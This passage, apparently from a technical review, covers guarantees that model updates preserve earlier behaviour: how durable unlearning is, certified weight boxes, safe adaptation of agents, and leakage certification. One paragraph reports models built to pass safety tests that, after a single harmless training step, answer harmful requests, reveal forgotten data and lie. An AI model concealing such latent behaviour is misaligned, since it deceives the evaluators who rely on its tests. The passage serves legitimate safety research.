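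Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested how durable such adjustments are in image classifiers. They tried to make a network forget a set of atypical aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. A network trained from scratch without these pictures classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the networks a little further on only the remaining images. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% after some of the unlearning methods, but hardly changed in the network trained from scratch.

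Methods that had moved the weights further from the original generally resisted this recovery better. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods to increase the distance. One trains the network to move further from the original weights while keeping its error on the remaining images low. Another adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on the remaining images. In a network with 11 million weights, about the size of the one they used, the noise alone produces a distance of about 66. Both methods resisted recovery much better than earlier ones, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

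Unlearning that moves weights only slightly may be especially unreliable in language models. Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that rounding an unlearned language model's weights to fewer digits can bring the knowledge back, and they suspect this happens because unlearning had moved each weight very little. For example, if unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 at one decimal place. Their own image classifiers did not show this effect.

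A related aim for developers who publish their weights is to slow harmful retraining. However, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that work through the spectra of the weight matrices.

The results on unlearning suggest a criterion that reverses the one for fine-tuning:

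‖w − r‖ ≥ d

A network with randomly reset weights meets this criterion for any d if the random values are large enough. The reset erases everything the network learned, including what it learned from the aeroplane pictures, so it classifies only about one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly. Requiring a minimum performance on ordinary images rules out such a network.

But a rescaled copy of the original network meets both the distance requirement and the floor without having forgotten anything. A developer therefore has to test for recovery directly, by training the model further and checking whether the forgotten material comes back. The developer also has to repeat the reference model's safety tests, because there is no longer a reason to trust the earlier results once the weights have moved far from that model.

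## Updates confined to a certified region of weights

In the model with two weights, no single cap on distance could both guarantee the old output and leave room for the new task, but a separate limit on each weight could. Such limits form a box around the reference model, with one dimension for each weight. If somebody proves that every model in the box still does the old task well enough, a developer can fine-tune on any data with any algorithm, as long as the weights stay inside the box.

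*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates such boxes for image and text classifiers. It also directly addresses the trivial case, here an update that leaves the model unchanged.

### A safe update and the largest safe region

Let θ be the current weights and M(θ, D) the change that an update method makes to them when it trains on a new dataset D. Let φ measure failure on the old task, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The method is δ-safe if

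average of φ with weights θ + M(θ, D) ≤ δ, for every dataset D

where the average runs over the inputs of the old task. "Every dataset" includes one that an attacker has chosen to do harm. The definition therefore can't require the model to learn anything from D, since nobody can promise good results on data that may be malicious. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out, a method that always returns a change of zero is safe by this definition, provided that the starting model already has an error of at most δ.

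Their repair is to look at the set of permitted weights instead of a single update. A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weights that contains the starting model and in which every model has an error of at most δ on the old task. The starting model alone forms such a region, but it permits only the do-nothing update. They therefore ask for the largest one:

maximise the size of T, subject to: every θ′ in T has an average φ of at most δ

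Control engineers make the same demand when they look for the least restrictive supervisor.

Suppose a model is safe as long as the score θ₁ + θ₂ is not negative, and training starts from (2, 1), where the score is 3. A box around this point with half-widths a and b lets θ₁ fall by up to a and θ₂ by up to b, so the lowest score in the box is 3 − a − b. Every model in the box is safe if a + b ≤ 3. Among these safe boxes, the area 4ab is largest when a = b = 1.5, which lets θ₁ range from 0.5 to 3.5 and θ₂ from −0.5 to 2.5.

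The largest box is also wider for weights that affect the old output less. In the fine-tuning example, the old input was (10, 0.1), so keeping the old output within 1 of its former value requires 10a + 0.1b ≤ 1. The largest such box has a = 0.05 and b = 5, which is more than enough for the new task's required increase of 2 in w₂.

### Checking every model in a box

A box contains infinitely many models, so nobody can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation instead replaces each number in the network's calculation with the range of values it can take.

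Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, ReLU(w · x), and w can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. For the input x = 2, the neuron's output lies between 1 and 3. The score for "brake" is twice that output, so it lies between 2 and 6. The score for "accelerate" equals the output, so it lies between 1 and 3. If the right answer is "brake", the method compares the lowest possible "brake" score with the highest possible "accelerate" score. Since 2 is less than 3, it counts this input as an error.

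This is a false alarm, because every network in the box scores "brake" twice as high as "accelerate". The method treats the two scores as independent, although both come from the same neuron. It can therefore prove the answer only if the half-width of the interval for w is below 1/3, although the answer holds for any half-width below 1.

False alarms never produce a false guarantee, but they shrink the box, leaving less room to learn. They also get worse as networks become deeper and wider. Uncertainty in an early layer spreads through all the later ones, so the calculated boxes tend to allow almost no change in the early layers and put most of the room in the last layers. The method is still fast, taking at most four times as long per example as running the network normally.

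### Finding the box and staying inside it

The search for the largest box puts a price, λ, on breaking the requirement. It looks for a balance in

size of the box + λ · (δ − worst error proved for the box)

by alternating between two steps. It adjusts the sides of the box to raise this total, then raises λ if the proved error exceeds δ and lowers it if there is slack, though never below zero. For the box around (2, 1), with the logarithm of the area as its size, the total is log a + log b + λ(3 − a − b), apart from a constant. At a price of zero the box grows past the safe limit, which drives the price up. The two steps balance at a = b = 1.5 and λ = 2/3.

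Because these adjustments need a measure of error that changes smoothly, the search uses the average probability that the network gives to the correct class instead of a count of wrong answers, which changes in jumps. The search may also end on a box that slightly breaks the requirement, so a final check calculates the box's guaranteed accuracy from the actual answers.

Clipping is a simple way to keep the model inside the box. After each training step, it moves any weight outside its range to the nearest end of that range. If training moves the model from (2, 1) to (−1, 3), clipping moves it to (0.5, 2.5). The model at (−1, 3) was safe, with a score of 2, so the box excludes some safe models.

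Anyone can check a finished model by comparing each weight with its range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that companies could use this to write terms of use for people who adapt a published model. But someone who has the weights can ignore the terms and skip the clipping.

After each task in a series, the developer calculates a box of allowed weights and keeps later training within the overlap of all the boxes. If θ₁ may lie between 0.5 and 3.5 for one task and between 0 and 2 for the next, it must stay between 0.5 and 2. The overlap always contains the current model, but it can only shrink, so learning may eventually stop. A developer who keeps some examples from earlier tasks can instead calculate a new box around the current weights for all the tasks together, which may give the weights more room to change.

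### From a sample to the whole task

The requirement concerns all inputs of the old task, but the calculation uses a finite sample. With N independent examples and an error measure between 0 and 1, the true error exceeds the calculated one by more than

√(log(1/β) / (2N))

with a probability of at most β. For 1,000 examples and β = 1%, this is 4.8 percentage points, so a developer who wants to guarantee an accuracy of 90% needs a calculated accuracy of at least 94.8%.

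This holds only if the examples had no influence on the model or the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out set, but their written procedure trains the model and calculates the box from the same sample. A developer who follows it should set aside separate examples for the final check.

In the MNIST experiments, the search also saved ten boxes as it ran, and later training could use any of them. If all ten guarantees must hold at once, the correction for 1,000 examples rises from 4.8 to 5.9 points.

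### Results for images and text

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, InterContiNet, that also keeps each weight within an interval. The method starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the ordinary accuracy. In one test, accuracy on the first task was 95.3% and the chosen share was 95%, so later training could not push that accuracy below 90.5%. This guarantee is based on the training data, so it may not hold for new images.

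The table shows average accuracy over five tasks that a network learned one after another, each with two classes of images. In the easiest setting, the tester tells the network which task an image belongs to. In the next, every task has the same two answers, such as odd and even. In the hardest, the network has to pick the right class out of all ten. Learning without Forgetting penalises changed outputs. The last column is for a network trained on all the tasks together.

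| Images and setting | Ordinary training | Elastic weight consolidation | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, same two answers | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, all ten classes | 19.0% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 64.7% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
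| CIFAR-10, same two answers | 69.2% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 15.6% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

A network that stops learning after the first task can average at most 20% in the hardest setting, because it never predicts the other eight classes. On CIFAR-10, InterContiNet scored best among the methods that learned the tasks one at a time, but it did no better than that limit, so a good first network left unchanged would have done about as well. On MNIST, it did learn later tasks, but its 40.7% was far below the 98.5% possible with all the data at once.

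Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran similar tests with boxes made as large as possible. Over 100 runs on MNIST, every method did well when the network was given the task's identity. In the two harder settings, every method's average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. Their method was competitive with the others and guaranteed a minimum accuracy, while InterContiNet's intervals often collapsed. Storing 15,000 old examples helped considerably, and with them the method beat A-GEM, which also stores old examples, in the hardest setting.

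Learning two MNIST tasks with the guarantee took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Calculating the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a larger network but updated only its last part after the first task. When every task had the same two answers, the method was more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy that methods without a guarantee achieved in practice. Some gap is normal, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the box, while the accuracy achieved in practice is that of a model trained to perform well.

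The experiments on text also updated only the last layer. Five existing language models each turned a comment into a list of numbers, and a single layer learned to label it as hate speech or not. The researchers trained this layer on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and calculated a box with a guaranteed balanced accuracy on it. They then updated the layer for five other collections of hate speech. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on hateful and harmless comments. A classifier that never reports hate speech therefore scores 50%, however rare hate speech is, and a guarantee above 50% rules it out.

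Confining the weights to the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new collections, but in other cases accuracy matched or exceeded the baseline. The guarantees for the old collection remained useful. The baseline used only M2-BERT, one of the five language models, so where another model scored higher, the reason may be its better representation of the text rather than the update method.

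A second test took a classifier that labels English texts as negative, neutral or positive and updated it for other languages. With the better language models, accuracy was close to that of elastic weight consolidation and occasionally higher, and the guarantee for English was again useful.

The language model stayed frozen in all the text experiments. If its owner replaces it with a new version, the last layer receives different inputs and the guarantee no longer applies.

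### When the largest region has the wrong shape

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues justify searching for the largest region by noting that adding models to a region can never make its best model worse. This reasoning applies when the larger region contains the smaller one, but with two boxes of different shapes, neither usually contains the other. Suppose the model at (2, 1) has to learn a new task that requires θ₁ = −0.5. The largest safe box extends down only to θ₁ = 0.5, so it excludes every solution. A box with a = 2.6 and b = 0.4 has less than half the area, 4.16 instead of 9, but it contains the safe solution (−0.5, 1).

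In one experimental search, the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the most learning came early. Later growth seemed to widen the ranges allowed for weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. The method therefore saves boxes during the search and stops before the largest one.

A developer can also steer the search by deciding in advance which weights to freeze. The developer can freeze the weights that matter most for the old task, using the importance values from elastic weight consolidation. With a small sample of the next task, the developer can instead freeze all weights except those that matter for that task. The table shows the effect on two MNIST tasks in the hardest setting.

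| Frozen weights | Share of weights frozen | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Most important for the old task | 5% | 39% |
| Least important for the new task | 50% | 35% |
| Least important for the new task | 82.5% | 73% |
| Least important for the new task | 95% | 5% |

The guarantee for the old task was valid, but without any steering, the updated network was right on only 20% of images from the second task. Always answering with one of the two new digits would have scored about 50%, so the update was close to useless.

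Steering does not weaken the guarantee, because the final check works for a box of any shape. But the best result needed examples of the next task, so the developer has to know roughly what the update will be for. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 25 percentage points over 15 runs.

The starting model also affects how much the network can learn. After the first MNIST task, the network was so confident in its first two digits that its weights had to change a lot before it would predict any other digit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore trained it to be less confident on random noise.

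A criterion can't rule out useless regions by setting a minimum volume. Suppose a developer doubles a hidden neuron's 784 incoming weights and halves its 10 outgoing weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The same rescaling turns a safe box of weights into another safe box with 2⁷⁷⁴ times the volume, but the models in it compute the same functions. A minimum score on the new task is a better test, because it shows whether the region allowed the weight changes required for that task.

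### Agents that must keep avoiding old dangers

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) requires a safe choice in every dangerous situation rather than safety on average, which is a poor requirement for an agent that acts in the world. For example, a robot that avoids 99% of the holes in its path still falls into the other 1%.

An engineer first writes a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead to danger at the next step, however unlikely that is. On a frozen lake, for example, moving towards a neighbouring hole is unsafe. The engineer does not need a complete model of the environment to write this rule. A program then lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in each.

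The agent always takes the action to which its network gives the highest probability. If M actions in a state are safe, that choice is certain to be safe when

total probability of the safe actions > M / (M + 1)

If three of four actions are safe, their total probability has to exceed 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, and the unsafe action has a probability below 25%. The condition is stricter than necessary. An agent that gives its only safe action 25% and each of four unsafe actions 18.75% will choose safely, but it fails the condition, which in this case requires more than 50%.

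The method looks for the largest box around the agent's weights in which this condition holds in every listed state. It measures size as the sum of the logarithms of the box's half-widths, so a half-width of zero would make the size minus infinity. The agent then learns the new task as usual, except that SafeAdapt clips the weights to the box after each learning step.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this in two simple grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it earns 1 point for each good apple and loses 1 point for each poisoned one, and the new task moves the apples. The table gives averages for agents that learned the old task and then the new one.

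| World and method | Old task: dangerous states with a safe choice | Old task: safe attempts | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4: no update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8: no update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
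| Ordinary training | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5: no update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary training | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt was the only method that learned the new task and stayed safe in every dangerous state of the old one. It did not lower the reward on the new task on the small lake, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.88 on the larger lake. The comparison with elastic weight consolidation uses only one penalty strength, 5,000, so a stronger penalty might have protected more of the old behaviour.

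Agents that stayed safe on the old task were not always still useful at it. On the small lake, one of the ten SafeAdapt agents never fell into a hole but no longer reached the old goal. In Poisoned Apple, the agents earned less than half of their former reward on the old task. Anisimov and colleagues state that the certified box might contain no agent that reaches the goal of either task. If performance on the old task still matters, the requirement has to include reaching its goal as well as avoiding its dangers.

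Whether an update is acceptable also depends on how success on the new task is measured. In Poisoned Apple, an agent succeeds when it has collected all the good apples, and the agent without an update did so every time. Its reward of −0.04 shows that it also picked up a poisoned one. The do-nothing update would therefore meet a minimum success rate of 100% but not a minimum reward of 0.5.

The guarantee covers only the dangers of the old task, so the updated agent could still step into a hole that the new task has added. The guarantee also requires a finite list of states, at least one safe action in each, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. An agent that sampled its actions could still choose an unsafe one.

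### Changes that the requirement does not count

An update can change many answers and still meet a requirement on average accuracy, because corrections offset new mistakes. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found this in language models. After they fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical questions, its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. A box certified for average accuracy on those subjects could allow this update, even if the new mistakes all concerned the same point of law.

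They propose to certify where the model's behaviour changes instead of how far its weights move. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can alter it later. After training, the old and new models answer the same stream of questions. The leakage is

share of inputs outside the declared scope on which the two models give different answers

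Measuring leakage requires no correct answers. Leakage would be zero if the declaration said that the update may affect everything, so each certificate must also give the share of questions the declaration covers. An unchanged model also passes, as it does under limits on distance.

Usama and Qadir tested models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. When they fine-tuned the models with small added matrices to teach a subject or a rule, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were inside the declared scope, and the rest were leakage. Penalising the squared size of weight changes did not solve the problem. For updates that taught a rule, this and other common remedies either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Training the new model to repeat the old model's answers on unlabelled questions worked better. A few hundred to a few thousand questions were then enough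 to certify that leakage was at most 5%.

This approach tests each update after training, whereas a certified box covers all permitted updates in advance. However, this approach works for whole language models, for which interval bounds are likely to be too loose to leave much room for updates. It is limited to clear decisions, such as multiple-choice answers. In open conversation, no update could pass the test, because processing the same requests in different groups changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies even when the model was unchanged.

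Some regulations create a demand for this kind of evidence. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify changes in advance, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the original one covered. Usama and Qadir point out that both rules rely on someone being able to show that an update changed only what its developer declared.

Tests of the starting model can't provide that evidence. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After a single training step on harmless data, the models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten, and lied. If the requirement covered those harmful requests, a valid box would exclude the weights this step produced, so clipping would have kept the model from reaching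 them. But somebody would first have to write that requirement and then prove that a useful box is valid for a model with three billion weights.

Other recent guarantees for language models depend on quantities that are hard to establish. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) removes the part of each training step that would change a measure of safety most directly. The remaining increase in the safety error is at most

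(L / 2) · (length of the step)²

where L limits how quickly the slope of that error can change. With L = 100, a thousand steps of length 0.01 could still add 5 to the error. The formula guarantees nothing until somebody proves a value for L.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proves that training changes a model's average probability of refusing harmful requests by at most C · √ε, where ε measures how far training has changed the part of the network believed to control refusals, and C depends on the network. If ε = 0.01 and C is 10 or more, the bound rules nothing out, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The paper uses separate experiments to test whether the chosen part really controls refusals, which the theorem does not show.

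*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the loss of certification as the main drawback of updating a model in use, because test reports and approvals all refer to one particular file. Its method keeps the weights in a region where the published file, which stores each weight in four bits, stays the same. The paper proves that the weights can't leave this region during training, but it relies on measurements for how much the model learns and forgets there.
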